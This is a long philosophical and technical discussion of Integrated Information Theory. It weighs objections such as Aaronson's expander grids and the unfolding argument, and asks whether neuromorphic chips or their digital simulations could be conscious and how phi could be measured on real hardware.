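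If such a calculation succeeded, a large mat might turn out to have a high Φ while doing nothing more than warming slightly under a constant voltage. Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) that results of this kind should count against the theory.

His example is a system of n numbers, each between 0 and p − 1, where p is prime. At each step, the system treats its numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, calculates the polynomial's value at n points, and keeps the remainders after division by p. With p = 7 and the numbers 2 and 3, the polynomial is 2 + 3x. Its values at x = 1 and x = 2 are 5 and 8, so the next state is 5 and 1. Every new number depends on every old one. CD and DVD players use this kind of arithmetic to correct errors.

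Aaronson used an early definition of Φ. It divides the system into two groups, randomises one, measures how unpredictable the other becomes, and adds the results for both directions. The division with the lowest value, after an adjustment for the size of the groups, gives Φ. For a slightly modified version of his system, which avoids a tie between divisions, he proved that

Φ = (n/2) × log₂ p

This is half the information the system can hold, and it grows without limit as n grows. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, it would exceed any plausible value for a human brain, although the system only evaluates polynomials.

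Aaronson answered the objection that no real circuit connects every part to every other by arguing that sparse circuits have the same property if their wiring forms an expander. In an expander, each part has only a few connections, but any division of the network into two large groups cuts many of them. Some error-correcting codes already use such wiring.

Tononi responded with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the conclusion and added that, under IIT, even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough. Aaronson noted that a square grid of n gates has a Φ of about √n, because a cut across the middle severs about √n connections. A grid of a million gates would therefore have a Φ of about 1,000. Cutting one connection splits a single line of gates, however long it is, so its Φ stays small.

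Tononi's best argument is that intuitions about grids are worth very little. People once found it obvious that the Sun circled the Earth, and nobody can check an intuition about grids by being one. He argued that a theory should instead start from the one case everyone knows, their own experience, and be tested on brains. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion, yet losing it barely affects consciousness. IIT can explain this by the lack of connections between the cerebellum's modules. Tononi also argued that a grid has more structure than it appears to. Someone staring at a blank wall experiences a vast number of locations, each near to some and far from others, and a grid's causal relations have a matching structure.

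Aaronson replied that the word "consciousness" gets its meaning from clear cases. If a new thermometer shows boiling water to be colder than ice, the thermometer is wrong, however elegant its design. *From cacophony to hierarchy* tests its own model in a similar way, by checking that it gives sensible results for a human and a thermostat. Aaronson also found the argument from the brain inconsistent. If common sense can't establish that a grid is unconscious, it can't establish that the cerebellum is unconscious either, since the cerebellum might have its own experience that nobody reports. In response to the wall example, he noted that people also experience a rope as a series of ordered points, yet IIT assigns almost no integrated information to a line of gates.

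The point about the cerebellum is the strongest, but it supports IIT only as an account of which parts of a brain contribute to a person's experience. Patients who lose the cerebellum can still report their experiences, which is evidence that the patients' consciousness does not depend on it. IIT explains this evidence without assuming anything about whether the cerebellum feels something by itself. The evidence therefore does not test what IIT implies for isolated objects that can't report anything, such as grids and nanowire mats.

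### What the later formulas change

Tononi noted that Aaronson had not used the third version of Φ, which was then current, but did not base his defence on this. The formulas have since changed again, and some parts of Aaronson's objection hold up less well than others. The rough calculations below apply the published formulas to Aaronson's and Tononi's examples, since exact calculations would be infeasible for large grids.

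The error-correcting circuit in a DVD player now scores zero if it only passes its results onward, because one-way systems have no φs. This is a small gain for IIT, since anyone could add wires from the outputs back to the inputs without making the circuit any more useful.

Under the 2023 formulas, φs still grows in proportion to √n for a square XOR grid without errors, in which every state has only one possible predecessor. An XOR gate with several inputs is on if an odd number of them were on. Noise on a single input makes the gate's output equally likely to be on or off, so each gate that loses an input to a cut adds 1 ibit to the loss. Any cut that divides the grid into two large pieces affects a number of gates proportional to the length of the grid's side.

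The 2025 revision has a much larger effect. The grid's φs is now zero without errors. With errors, it depends on P, the probability of the most likely next state, because φs can't exceed either −log₂ P or the loss from the cut, and that loss shrinks as P falls. In a grid of a million gates, the cut affects roughly 1,000 of them, and φs peaks at about 7 ibits, when P is about 0.7%. In a grid of a trillion gates, the cut affects about a million, and the peak is about 16 ibits. φs still has no upper limit as the grid grows, but making the grid a million times larger only slightly more than doubles the peak.

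This does not remove Aaronson's objection, because the objection concerns the amount of consciousness, which Φ measures, and the revision did not change Φ. Nobody has calculated Φ for a large XOR grid, so it is unknown whether it would exceed a brain's. But the revised theory does not rule this out, and its supporters would presumably still accept the result.

A nanowire mat resembles Tononi's grid in its layout. At the density used by Díaz Schneider and colleagues, one square centimetre would hold 250,000 wires, and a straight cut across the middle would cross about 1,100. Quadrupling the area would only double that number. A junction's influence also fades with distance, roughly as the inverse square in a uniform sheet, so a junction ten times as far away receives about a hundredth of the effect. But a junction is much less sensitive than a XOR gate. Noise in a neighbour shifts its voltage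 a little and seldom reverses what it does next, so the same cut removes far less than 1 ibit per junction. A mat would probably have a much lower φs than a XOR grid of the same size, if it formed a single complex at all.

Someone who shares Aaronson's view can still use the theory to rule machines out, because he denied only that a large Φ is sufficient for consciousness and allowed that it might be one necessary condition among many. On that view, a crossbar or a computer that breaks up into tiny complexes would fail the condition. A mat with a high Φ would meet it, but its lack of intelligent behaviour would still be a reason to doubt that it is conscious. Under IIT, that lack is not a reason for doubt, because the theory treats an idle mat and a mat that recognises handwriting alike if their junctions have the same causal structure and are in the same state.

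## Same behaviour, different integrated information

IIT also allows the reverse case, in which two machines do exactly the same thing but only one is conscious. Any claim that a neuromorphic chip might be conscious without its simulation being conscious depends on this possibility. Computational functionalists reject that possibility because they hold that a system's computation determines whether it is conscious.

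### The case for functionalism

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* distinguishes two versions of functionalism, one in which only the relation between inputs and outputs matters and one in which the method matters too. Bubble sort and merge sort, for example, both put a list in order but go through different steps. A simulation that only imitated a chip's outputs would satisfy just the first version. A simulation that updates every neuron and synapse also satisfies the second, at least at the level of neurons.

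Functionalism is most persuasive for detailed simulations like this. Suppose a woman looks at a tomato and says that it is red. A chain of neural events leads from her eyes to her mouth, and each neuron affects the others only through when it fires. If a surgeon replaces one neuron with a device that fires whenever the neuron would have, given the same inputs, the chain stays intact. So do her memories of the tomato and her thoughts about what seeing red is like, as far as these depend on which neurons fire. Any change in her experience would make no difference to what she could say, do or remember, and functionalists see no reason to believe in such a change. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch acknowledge that functionalists have a stronger case for a detailed brain simulation than for a machine that only behaves like a person, because the simulation reproduces all the relevant roles inside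 the brain.

### Being and doing

IIT's defenders answer that consciousness is not something a system does. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi use the example of a blank screen with a single dot. A camera system can find the dot and point at it. A person who does the same also experiences the space around the dot. They argue that the camera system's success at the task is irrelevant unless something inside it could account for the structure of that experience.

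Albantakis and Tononi argue that if the causes and effects inside a system can account for every aspect of an experience, the system needs nothing else to be conscious, not even biology. In their view, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person.

The camera example is a weaker objection to functionalism than it looks. People can do much more than point at a dot: they can say which edge is nearer, imagine the dot elsewhere and describe the space around it. Functionalists agree that sharing one ability doesn't guarantee the same experience. The example doesn't show that two systems could share all their abilities, and the steps that produce them, yet differ in experience. IIT's claim that they could rests on its postulates, and critics have asked what evidence could ever support that claim.

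### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, maintain that no experiment could. Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which in turn rely on people's reports of their experience.
2. For every network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network, in which influence runs only one way, that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The reverse is also true.
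3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs unless it measures what happens inside them.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

IIT is then false if the feed-forward network can be conscious. If the network can't be conscious, no experiment can confirm this, so the theory lies outside science.

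The second premise rests on mathematical theorems, and the match in behaviour can be made arbitrarily close. Tononi and Koch accept the premise for computations that finish within a fixed number of steps, and they call the feed-forward equivalent of a human brain a "perfect" zombie.

The two neurons that copy each other show how unfolding works. To unfold them over ten steps, an engineer builds eleven pairs in a row, in which each neuron copies the opposite neuron in the previous pair. If the copying is as reliable as before, the last pair has the same probability of being in each state as the original pair has after ten steps. But influence now runs only forwards, so the 22 neurons together have a φs of zero, while the original two had 1.37 ibits at 90% reliability.

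Doerig and colleagues apply this to a person with a feed-forward implant in place of the brain areas that process sound. The implant turns incoming spikes into the same outgoing spikes as the original tissue, so the rest of the brain receives the same signals. The person still says that the rain sounds like music, and every hearing experiment gives the same result as before.

An engineer could try something similar on a neuromorphic chip. BrainScaleS-2 has 512 neuron circuits, enough for 64 copies of an eight-neuron network, which would cover 63 steps. This count is rough, because a spike doesn't carry a neuron's voltage to its next copy and the engineer would need extra circuits to transfer it. Under IIT, the eight neurons with feedback might form a complex, but the unfolded network could not. Single neuron circuits in the unfolded network might still be small complexes because of the feedback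 inside them. On the chip, both versions would send their spikes through the same shared router, which may prevent a large complex in either.

A chip and its simulation are another such pair. Suppose engineers train a network to describe what it sees and run it on both machines. Noise would keep the two from firing identically, but the simulation could include noise with the same statistics, and no conversation would reveal which machine was which. Inspecting the hardware would show different currents, and people disagree only about whether that difference matters for consciousness.

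Conversely, Doerig and colleagues show how to raise a network's integrated information as high as one likes without changing its outputs. An engineer adds a highly integrated component and a one-way circuit that undoes its effect. The polynomial device in Aaronson's objection to IIT would work, because a simple one-way circuit can recover the numbers it started with from the ones it produces. A laptop could gain a large complex this way from a part that contributes nothing to what the laptop does. In principle, the added part could even have the structure of an experience of smelling ham while the machine reports seeing a cat.

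Doerig and colleagues accept that measures inspired by IIT may track consciousness in people. They suggest that waking brains are highly integrated because integration processes information efficiently. Feed-forward networks usually need many more neurons than equivalent networks with feedback, and space in the skull is limited. Tononi and Koch explain the evolution of integration in much the same way, citing simulated creatures that evolved over 60,000 generations to run mazes. In those simulations, better adaptation was associated with more integrated information. Both sides expect integration and waking to go together in brains, so finding them together can't show which side is right about machines.

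### A tollbooth with three bits

Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, use two small circuits of equal memory, which avoids the objection that unfolded networks are absurdly large. Each circuit controls a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. The task requires eight internal states, and three bits have exactly eight combinations, so the designer only has to decide which combination stands for which state.

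For the first circuit, Hanson and Walker assigned the combinations at random. The starting state is 000, one coin leads to 110, a second to 010, and so on. The bits then influence one another in loops, and Φ is above zero in every state. For the second circuit, they chose combinations that make influence between the bits run one way, which gives a Φ of zero. Ordinary binary counting has this property, since whether a digit changes depends only on the digits to its right. (Neither circuit makes errors, so both would have a φs of zero under the 2025 revision.)

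Hanson and Walker make the dilemma more precise by describing the tollbooths at two levels. The most abstract description lists a machine's states and the order in which they occur. A more detailed description also gives each state's pattern of bits, and IIT calculates Φ from this detailed description. Researchers who test IIT on people usually infer consciousness at the abstract level, from behaviour such as sleep or a spoken report. By that standard, the two tollbooths must be equally conscious or unconscious, and IIT is already false. If researchers infer consciousness from the bit patterns instead, they use the same facts as the theory, and no observation can contradict it. Hanson and Walker conclude that a theory's predictions about consciousness should not depend on differences below the level at which researchers infer it.

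A chip and its simulation would present the same choice, because the network has the same states in both but is implemented by different physical parts.

### Can the theory be tested on people first?

The fourth premise of the unfolding argument is easier to question than the second. Researchers can't assume at the outset which brain activity indicates consciousness, but they can check a measure on people who can report their experience and then use it on people who can't. Tononi and Koch describe one such measure, the perturbational complexity index, which measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. The index was high in every conscious person tested by the time they wrote, and it fell in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia.

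The premise also undermines theories that Doerig and colleagues want to exempt, such as global workspace theory, which says that consciousness arises when information is broadcast throughout the brain. They exempt it because a feed-forward network can broadcast too. But a large enough table of stored answers could produce the same behaviour without broadcasting anything. A workspace theorist who denies that the table is conscious has to use evidence about its internal workings, just as a supporter of IIT does. If nobody may use such evidence, the only theories left are those about inputs and outputs.

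The philosopher Niccolò Negro, whom Albantakis and Tononi cite, sees the dispute as one between approaches that start from experience and approaches that start from third-person data. On the first approach, a theory is supported by how it explains the structure of experience, so identical outputs from two machines do not count against it. Tononi and Koch would likewise apply IIT to harder cases only after it had succeeded in cases where reports can be trusted.

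This is a reasonable defence of using IIT on patients, but it gives less support for extending the theory to chips. When someone falls asleep, the brain's causal structure and its functions both change, so a theory based on either can explain the result. A chip and its simulation perform the same functions but differ in causal structure, and experiments on ordinary brains do not separate function from causal structure in this way.

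Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, object that starting from experience doesn't help either. If consciousness depends on something that makes no difference to behaviour, people's reports are not reliable evidence of it. But IIT bases its axioms on reports of experience, so accepting the theory would undermine those axioms. A supporter could answer that the axioms come from experience itself and not from reports about it, but a feed-forward system that behaved exactly like Tononi would have written the same axioms with the same confidence.

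### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan adapts a thought experiment that Chalmers made popular and imagines copying Tononi gradually. Tiny robots enter his brain and take over its neurons one by one. Each robot sends a neuron's inputs to an outside computer, which calculates the output and returns it. The connections between replaced neurons also move into the software, until the computer simulates the whole brain. Behaviour stays the same throughout. Consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or persist, and functionalists expect it to persist.

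Replacing the neurons with different kinds of hardware shows where IIT has to place a change:

| Hardware that replaces all the neurons | What IIT implies |
|---|---|
| Analog circuits with private wires | Much the same consciousness, if each circuit qualifies as a unit |
| Analog circuits that send spikes through a shared router | The large complex probably breaks up |
| One small processor per neuron, with private wires | The large complex probably breaks up |
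| One computer that simulates every neuron | Only tiny complexes remain |

These are inferences from the published rules, and the calculation for the 117-unit computer supports only the last. The table assumes the same spikes in every case. IIT's dividing line also runs between two kinds of neuromorphic hardware, so it does not simply separate neuromorphic from conventional hardware. Most existing mixed-signal chips are of the second kind.

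In the third case, each processor sends the same spikes down the same wires as the analog circuit it replaced, so nothing changes at the level of neurons. But a processor built like the 117-unit computer has a φs of zero as a whole, so it can't count as a unit. A smaller part of it might, but that part would not necessarily behave like the neuron.

Shanahan expects IIT's supporters to choose gradual fading, but the theory also allows sudden changes. Tononi and Koch predict that if someone slowly weakened the roughly 200 million fibres that join the two halves of the brain, a minimal further change would at some point split one experience into two. Replacement could likewise shrink the main complex neuron by neuron and then break it up suddenly, once smaller groups of the remaining neurons had a higher φs than the whole.

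Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, finds neither outcome believable. He considers it highly implausible that replacing one neuron could end all experience. If experience faded instead, he argues, the person would be aware of it but unable to say so, because the altered brain would still produce the old behaviour. He also imagines switching back and forth between the neurons and the computer, which would make parts of someone's experience come and go during a normal conversation.

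Supporters of IIT have to accept that the person would go on insisting that nothing had changed, even though this would eventually be false. They need not accept that the person would notice the change, because noticing is itself an experience and could fade with the rest.

Shanahan makes this awkward for IIT by choosing Tononi as the patient. The copy keeps defending IIT until someone shows him a scan of his head and he learns that a computer is simulating his brain. He can distrust the scan, deny that he is conscious or give up his objection to functionalism. The original Tononi holds that his own consciousness is the one thing he can't doubt, so the copy does too. He can't reasonably distrust the scan either, so he has to accept functionalism. The real Tononi must reply that the copy is mistaken about being conscious. But both men became certain through matching chains of cause and effect,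 and neither calculated the Φ of his own brain first. Shanahan sees no reason in IIT why one man's certainty should count as knowledge and the other's not.

He also imagines offering Tononi $10,000 to undergo torture while the computer is running his brain, with all memory of it erased before his neurons take over again. Shanahan thinks that even the most committed supporter of IIT would refuse. This proves less than the argument about knowledge, because someone who is 90% sure that the simulation feels nothing still has good reason to avoid a 10% chance of agony.

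### Connecting a chip to a brain

At the end of *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch propose a test that a scientist could in principle undergo. A surgeon would connect a neuromorphic microcircuit to the scientist's brain. IIT predicts that the scientist's experience would change if and only if the circuit became part of the brain's main complex.

DYNAP-SE2 would suit the test better than BrainScaleS because it runs at about biological speed. But it has far fewer neurons than the cortex, so any change in experience might be too small to notice. Its shared router might also keep most of its neurons out of the complex.

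Even a much larger circuit could not distinguish an analog chip from its simulation. Suppose the experimenters swap the chip for a processor that sends the brain exactly the same spikes. IIT may imply that the scientist's experience changes, because the processor drops out of the complex. But the scientist's own neurons behave as before, so the scientist will give the same report. The scientist also could not notice a change privately and remember it, because memories depend on those same neurons.

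The test might reveal more if the experimenters varied the strength of the connection. They could calculate in advance the strength at which the circuit should join the complex, then check whether the scientist reports an abrupt change at that point. Functionalists could also explain a change, because stronger connections alter the brain's spikes, but they would have no particular reason to expect it at that strength. A correct prediction would favour IIT, although it would not show that a simulation of the circuit lacks what the circuit has.

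A University of Tokyo proposal applies the same idea to half a brain. It would join a mechanical hemisphere to a biological one so that a person could find out at first hand whether the machine is conscious. The rationale is that neither watching a machine from outside nor measuring its internal mechanisms can show this. However, Koch expects that a strong enough link between two brains would end both minds and create a single new one, GeekWire reported. If the same happened with a conscious machine, the person who agreed to the test would no longer exist to learn the result.

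### Other views of brain-like hardware

One recent version of functionalism agrees with IIT that outputs are not enough. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, require that a computation's states be real distinctions within the machine, which an experimenter can alter with lawful effects. Their example has two bits, x and y, and an input. At each step, x copies y, while y takes the previous value of x, or its opposite if the input is on. The output is x. They compare three machines that give the same outputs:

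- The first has a lasting register for each bit. If an experimenter changes the register for y, everything that depends on y changes accordingly.
- The second is unfolded and has a separate part for y at every step. To hold y at 0, an experimenter has to intervene on many parts.
- The third stores the correct output for every possible history of inputs. Nothing in it plays the role of y.

Only the first machine has the same internal organisation as the original. Functionalists therefore don't have to accept IIT to deny that an unfolded brain is equivalent to a real one.

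This view gives a chip no automatic advantage over its simulation. On a laptop, each simulated neuron's voltage has a lasting place in memory, and changing the stored number alters later spikes much as changing the charge on a capacitor would. Kanai and Ma leave open whether stored-program computers qualify. Unlike IIT, they allow that a unit could be a combination of several pieces of hardware and that a machine might support experience at more than one grain. Both differences would help a simulation, because its neurons could then matter whatever the transistors beneath them do. Kanai and Ma's mathematics applies only to deterministic systems with finitely many states and discrete time steps, so it does not yet cover noisy analog neurons.

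Someone could also favour the chip for a reason unrelated to integration. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes the view that the computations behind consciousness are essentially analog, and that digital machines can only approximate them. If that is true, no digital simulation is conscious, but a neuromorphic system might be. But nobody has shown that the brain computes anything a digital machine can't, or that consciousness would depend on such a computation.

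Biological naturalism, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth defended in 2025, gives neither machine a better claim to consciousness. Kanai and Ma describe it as the view that consciousness may require causal powers of living things, such as metabolism, cell membranes or an organism's maintenance of itself. An analog neuron has none of these, even if its currents follow the same equation as a membrane's. Kanai and Ma reply that biological naturalists need to say what these features contribute and why no other material could do the same.

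Some neuroscientists and neuromorphic engineers are more hopeful. They imagine a neuromorphic twin that develops alongside a biological brain, and argue that the remaining differences between the two are not fundamental and shrink as chip designs copy more of the brain. This argument counts against the view that consciousness strictly requires biology. But if the twin is conscious because it performs the right functions, the argument doesn't favour the chip over a simulation.

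*From cacophony to hierarchy*, the September 2026 framework that rates physical integration as more likely in neuromorphic hardware, leaves the choice among these positions to its users. It sorts theories by the level of organisation critical to each: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, or the organism in its environment. Users assign a credence to each level, and the model combines these credences with evidence about the system. For current large language models, the results range from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the credences and on how users interpret the evidence.

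A chip and a faithful simulation of it match at the first two levels but could differ at the third, where IIT belongs. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has 20% credence that the third level is the critical one. If it is, they give the chip a 30% chance of being conscious and the simulation 5%. If another level is critical, they give both machines the same chance. Ignoring the links between levels that the full model includes, the chip's overall chance of being conscious is only 5 percentage points higher than the simulation's. The gap would be 20 points if they had 80% credence in the third level and kept their other judgements the same.

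## What it would take to measure a real chip

Nobody appears to have published a value of φs or Φ for BrainScaleS, Neurogrid or a DYNAP chip, or for a model of any of them. Nobody seems to have published values for simpler proxies either.

In *Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness*, Ulhaq (2024) proposes measuring Φ in brains, training a simulated spiking network until its Φ matches, and then building the network in neuromorphic hardware. Ulhaq does not calculate any Φ values. The plan also assumes that a network keeps its Φ when engineers move it onto a chip, which contradicts IIT.

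In *Consciousness Driven Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity*, Yadav, Chaudhary and Kumar (2024) calculate a quantity they call φ and use it to adjust synapses while a network learns to recognise images. Their φ measures how much a layer's present state reveals about its past state. They calculate it without cutting the layer into parts, so a layer of neurons that each remembered their own state but never affected one another could score highly.

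*Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* reports Φ values for small brain circuits, calculated with the 2023 formulas and the PyPhi software. A chip is much easier to open up and control than a brain, so poor access doesn't explain the lack of a similar study of a chip.

### The size of the search

A system of n on/off units has 2ⁿ states, and its transition table needs a row for each. Each row holds one probability per unit, because IIT requires the units to be conditionally independent. The analyst must then consider every subset of the units as a possible complex, and every way of cutting each subset.

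| | 10 units | 20 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | 1,024 | About 1 million | About 10¹⁵⁴ |
| Probabilities in the table | 10,240 | About 21 million | About 7 × 10¹⁵⁶ |
| Candidate sets of units | 1,023 | About 1 million | About 10¹⁵⁴ |
| Ways to cut the full set | About 40 million | About 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | More than 10⁹²⁴ |

The last row extends the counts in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which lists 150 cuts for four units and 1,061 for five. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) describes the search for the minimum partition as growing like n factorial.

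For a single current state, ten units have about 117 million combinations of a subset and a cut. A computer that tested a million cuts per second would finish in two minutes. For 20 units, the same computer would need about 43,000 years to test the cuts of the full set alone. Larger grains add further searches, because every possible grouping of parts into macro units has its own table.

Calculating Φ takes longer still. Under the third version of the theory, the time for a system of n units grows as n × 53ⁿ (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019, *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*), so each extra unit multiplies it by more than 50. The paper puts the practical limit at 10 to 12 units unless the system has some special structure.

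*On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* points out that papers using the third version of the theory usually report Φ for a subsystem the researcher has chosen, because comparing all the candidates would take too long. A value obtained this way for 10 neurons on a chip wouldn't show that those neurons form a complex.

Treating BrainScaleS-2 as 512 units, one for each of its neuron circuits, oversimplifies the chip because it reduces each neuron to a single on/off state and leaves out the circuits that carry spikes.

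### Why a conventional computer is easier to analyse

Sparse wiring removes most of this work. A set of units has a φs of zero unless each unit can reach every other through connections within the set, so an analyst can discard any set that fails this condition without testing any cuts. In a one-way ring of 20 units, the only set of two or more units that passes is the whole ring. If every unit is connected to every other, all 1,048,555 such sets pass.

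Wiring also affects the size of the table. A logic gate with two inputs has four input combinations, so four rows describe it completely, whatever the size of the machine around it. A BrainScaleS-2 neuron with 256 active synapses has 2²⁵⁶ input combinations. An equation for the neuron can replace the rows, but the calculation still has to average over the combinations whenever it cuts those inputs.

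Bottlenecks also allowed shortcuts in the analysis of the 117-unit computer, which a densely connected chip would not offer.

Regular structure can help even where connections are plentiful. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies rings of N units in which each unit takes the exclusive-or of itself and its next two neighbours. He proves that the ring is a complex in every state if N is at least 8 and not divisible by 3. When all the units are on,

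Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 20 units this gives at least 27 million, and for 512 units more than 10⁹⁷⁰⁷, without any search. The result strengthens Aaronson's objection that the theory gives enormous scores to useless circuits.

The proof would not apply to an analog chip, because it requires identical units and no two analog neurons are identical. Mayeux's units also never make errors, so under the revised 2025 measure the ring would have a φs of zero and would not be a complex.

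### The 2025 proposal

Half of the research Marshall and colleagues proposed in November 2025 aims to reduce the computation needed to estimate φs. They would examine only the states most likely to have a high φs and use the pattern of connections to choose promising cuts. They would also sample states and cuts at random to obtain a confidence interval or test whether φs is zero. They would gauge the errors by comparing estimates with exact values in small networks and extrapolating to larger ones.

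Estimates of φs on a chip would have to be accurate enough to rank overlapping sets of neurons. Testing only whether φs is zero would reveal little, because a set with a positive φs is not a complex if an overlapping set has a higher φs.

The other half is the comparison described earlier, in which a model of a neuromorphic computer simulates a small target system. Marshall and colleagues would derive the model's transition table from its design, add controlled randomness to both systems, and tune the computer until its behaviour at a larger grain matches the target's probabilities. The source of the randomness matters because random spikes from outside the candidate system would count as background conditions and would not give the system alternatives of its own within the smallest time step.

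One suggested way to compare the two cause–effect structures is to try every relabelling of the units and keep the best match. Four units have only 24 relabellings, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so larger structures would need a faster method.

The computer could turn out to have no meaningful structure, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or a rich structure that matches it. A match would be the first calculated support for the expectation that brain-like hardware can succeed where a conventional computer fails, though it would cover only one small design. Finding no meaningful structure would be just as limited, because a model that carries spikes through a shared router could break up while one that uses private wires stayed whole. A model built on the assumption that neuromorphic architectures lack bottlenecks might leave out the circuits most likely to break up a complex.

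Even if the simulations ran on BrainScaleS, the transition table would come from a model, so the planned work alone would not measure the chip.

The proposal was one of three winners that split $100,000 equally, about $33,000 each, according to the Institute of Noetic Sciences' *Linda G. O'Bryant Noetic Sciences Research Prize* page. The prize was for essays, and its criteria favoured "non-local" and non-computable theories of consciousness, so winning it is little evidence that the method will work. Brock University's *Brock-led team explores framework for researching machine consciousness* (2026), a notice from Marshall's university, describes plans but no results. The team doesn't appear to have published results or announced a larger grant since.

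### Measuring hardware instead of a model

Marshall and colleagues don't regard the transition table as a major obstacle for artificial systems, because it follows from the architecture and update rules. That is true of a model, but on an analog chip the probabilities also depend on noise and manufacturing irregularities, so an experimenter has to estimate them from repeated trials.

He and colleagues worked out how many trials such claims need, using simulated networks of four and five units. To establish that φs is above some value with an error rate of α, an experiment needs on average at least

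ln(1/α) / D

trials. D measures how much each trial helps to distinguish the real system from the most similar system for which the claim is false. For one four-unit network, they established that φs was above 1.004 ibits after a median of 39,000 trials. That test assumed the type of unit was known and only four reliabilities were not. A simpler method that left all 64 probabilities in the table open needed 7.5 million.

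If setting, running and reading four circuits took one millisecond, 39,000 trials would take 39 seconds and 7.5 million would take about two hours. A first measurement on four neuron circuits therefore looks feasible, provided the experimenter can set every relevant part, including those in the router.

Leaving part of the system unrecorded can ruin the measurement. When He and colleagues left one of four units unrecorded, networks whose φs differed by as much as 1.13 ibits produced identical data. More trials would not tell these networks apart, and any valid 95% confidence interval had to be at least 1.02 ibits wide on average, when the highest φs possible for four units was 1.21 ibits. DYNAP-SE2 lets users observe just one membrane voltage per core at a time, so an experimenter who wants to measure more than spikes could easily face this problem.

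φs can also jump. The theory chooses the minimum partition by the loss per connection but reports the total loss. When two cuts with different numbers of connections swap places, the reported value changes abruptly. In one network, φs was 1.13 ibits at an exact tie between cuts and 0.33 after an arbitrarily small fall in one unit's reliability. He and colleagues found 849 such jumps in 400 random networks of four units, and almost all changed φs by at least a quarter.

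Near a jump in φs, the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the distance h to the jump. In one example, D was 0.594h², so with α at 5% the minimum is about 50,000 trials at h = 0.01 and about 200,000 at h = 0.005. If an analog chip's thresholds drifted during a long experiment, its true φs could jump before the experimenter finished measuring it.

It would be easier to show that a group of neurons is not a complex than to show that it is. A single overlapping set with a higher φs would rule the group out, but confirming that it is a complex would require comparing its φs with that of every overlapping set.

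### How well proxies track exact values

Because exact calculations are feasible only up to about a dozen units, several groups have devised measures that work on recordings. Barrett and Seth's empirical phi compares how well the present state of the whole system predicts its past with how well the separate parts predict theirs. *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* (Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, 2016) defines a decoding-based version as the amount of information about the past that is lost if someone decodes the present state as though the parts were independent. Geometric phi is the distance between the system's probabilities and those of the most similar system whose parts do not influence each other.

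Nilsen and colleagues tested several proxies on 2,032 random networks of three to six units, small enough to compute Φ exactly under the third version of the theory. They took each network's highest Φ in any state and checked whether the proxies ranked the networks in the same order, using a correlation that would equal 1 if the rankings were identical.

| Proxy | All networks | Without networks whose highest Φ was exactly 0 or 1 |
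|---|---|---|
| Number of states the network can reach | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Decoding-based phi | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Compressibility of the recording | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The second column is more informative because part of the proxies' success comes from telling networks with a highest Φ of 0 or 1, which are mostly reducible systems and simple loops, apart from the rest. A low score usually meant a low Φ, but networks with high scores varied widely in Φ, and some with a high decoding-based phi had almost no exact Φ. A proxy could therefore help rule out a high Φ in a chip but would be weak evidence for one.

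The false positives arise partly because many proxies ignore the direction of influence. They cut connections both ways, so even a strictly one-way network can appear integrated.

Nilsen and colleagues did not test empirical or geometric phi, and Marshall and colleagues say that no one has systematically checked these two or the decoding-based version against φs. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) makes a start by calculating a geometric measure alongside φs and two versions of Φ. The older results don't carry over easily to the current theory because all 2,032 networks were deterministic, and under the 2025 revision each has a φs of zero.

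Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six proxy measures on simulated networks of eight units and found that no two agreed consistently.

Other shortcuts start from the exact definition and skip part of the search. One assumes that the minimum partition always separates a single unit from the rest, and its results had a correlation of 0.999 with the exact Φ. But it still needs the full transition table, and the computation required still grows exponentially, so researchers can use it to analyse only slightly larger networks.

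### When the recordings match

If a chip and its simulation run the same four neurons and produce the same spikes, any formula that uses only those spikes must give both the same result. This more basic weakness of proxies affects empirical, decoding-based and geometric phi, however accurately they track Φ elsewhere. Small differences in the recordings would change the scores, but those differences would reflect how faithful the simulation was, not how the hardware was built.

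Disturbing only the neurons does not solve this. The perturbational complexity index, which is used on patients, measures how hard the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is to compress. Ulhaq gives a range of 0.31 to 0.70 for awake volunteers, with lower values in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

An engineer could imitate the test by injecting current into one neuron circuit and compressing the record of the spikes that follow. If the simulation is accurate, adding the same current to the corresponding simulated neuron produces the same spikes and the same index, even though the disturbance travels through a processor instead of analog circuits.

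Another limitation of the index on chips is that it measures the variety of the response. Mayner's 2023 dissertation, *Integrated Information Theory*, explains that variety can stand in for integrated information only where integration can be assumed. That assumption is reasonable for an intact cortex, which is densely connected, but not for a chip whose integration is in doubt. Unconnected noisy neurons would also produce recordings that are hard to compress.

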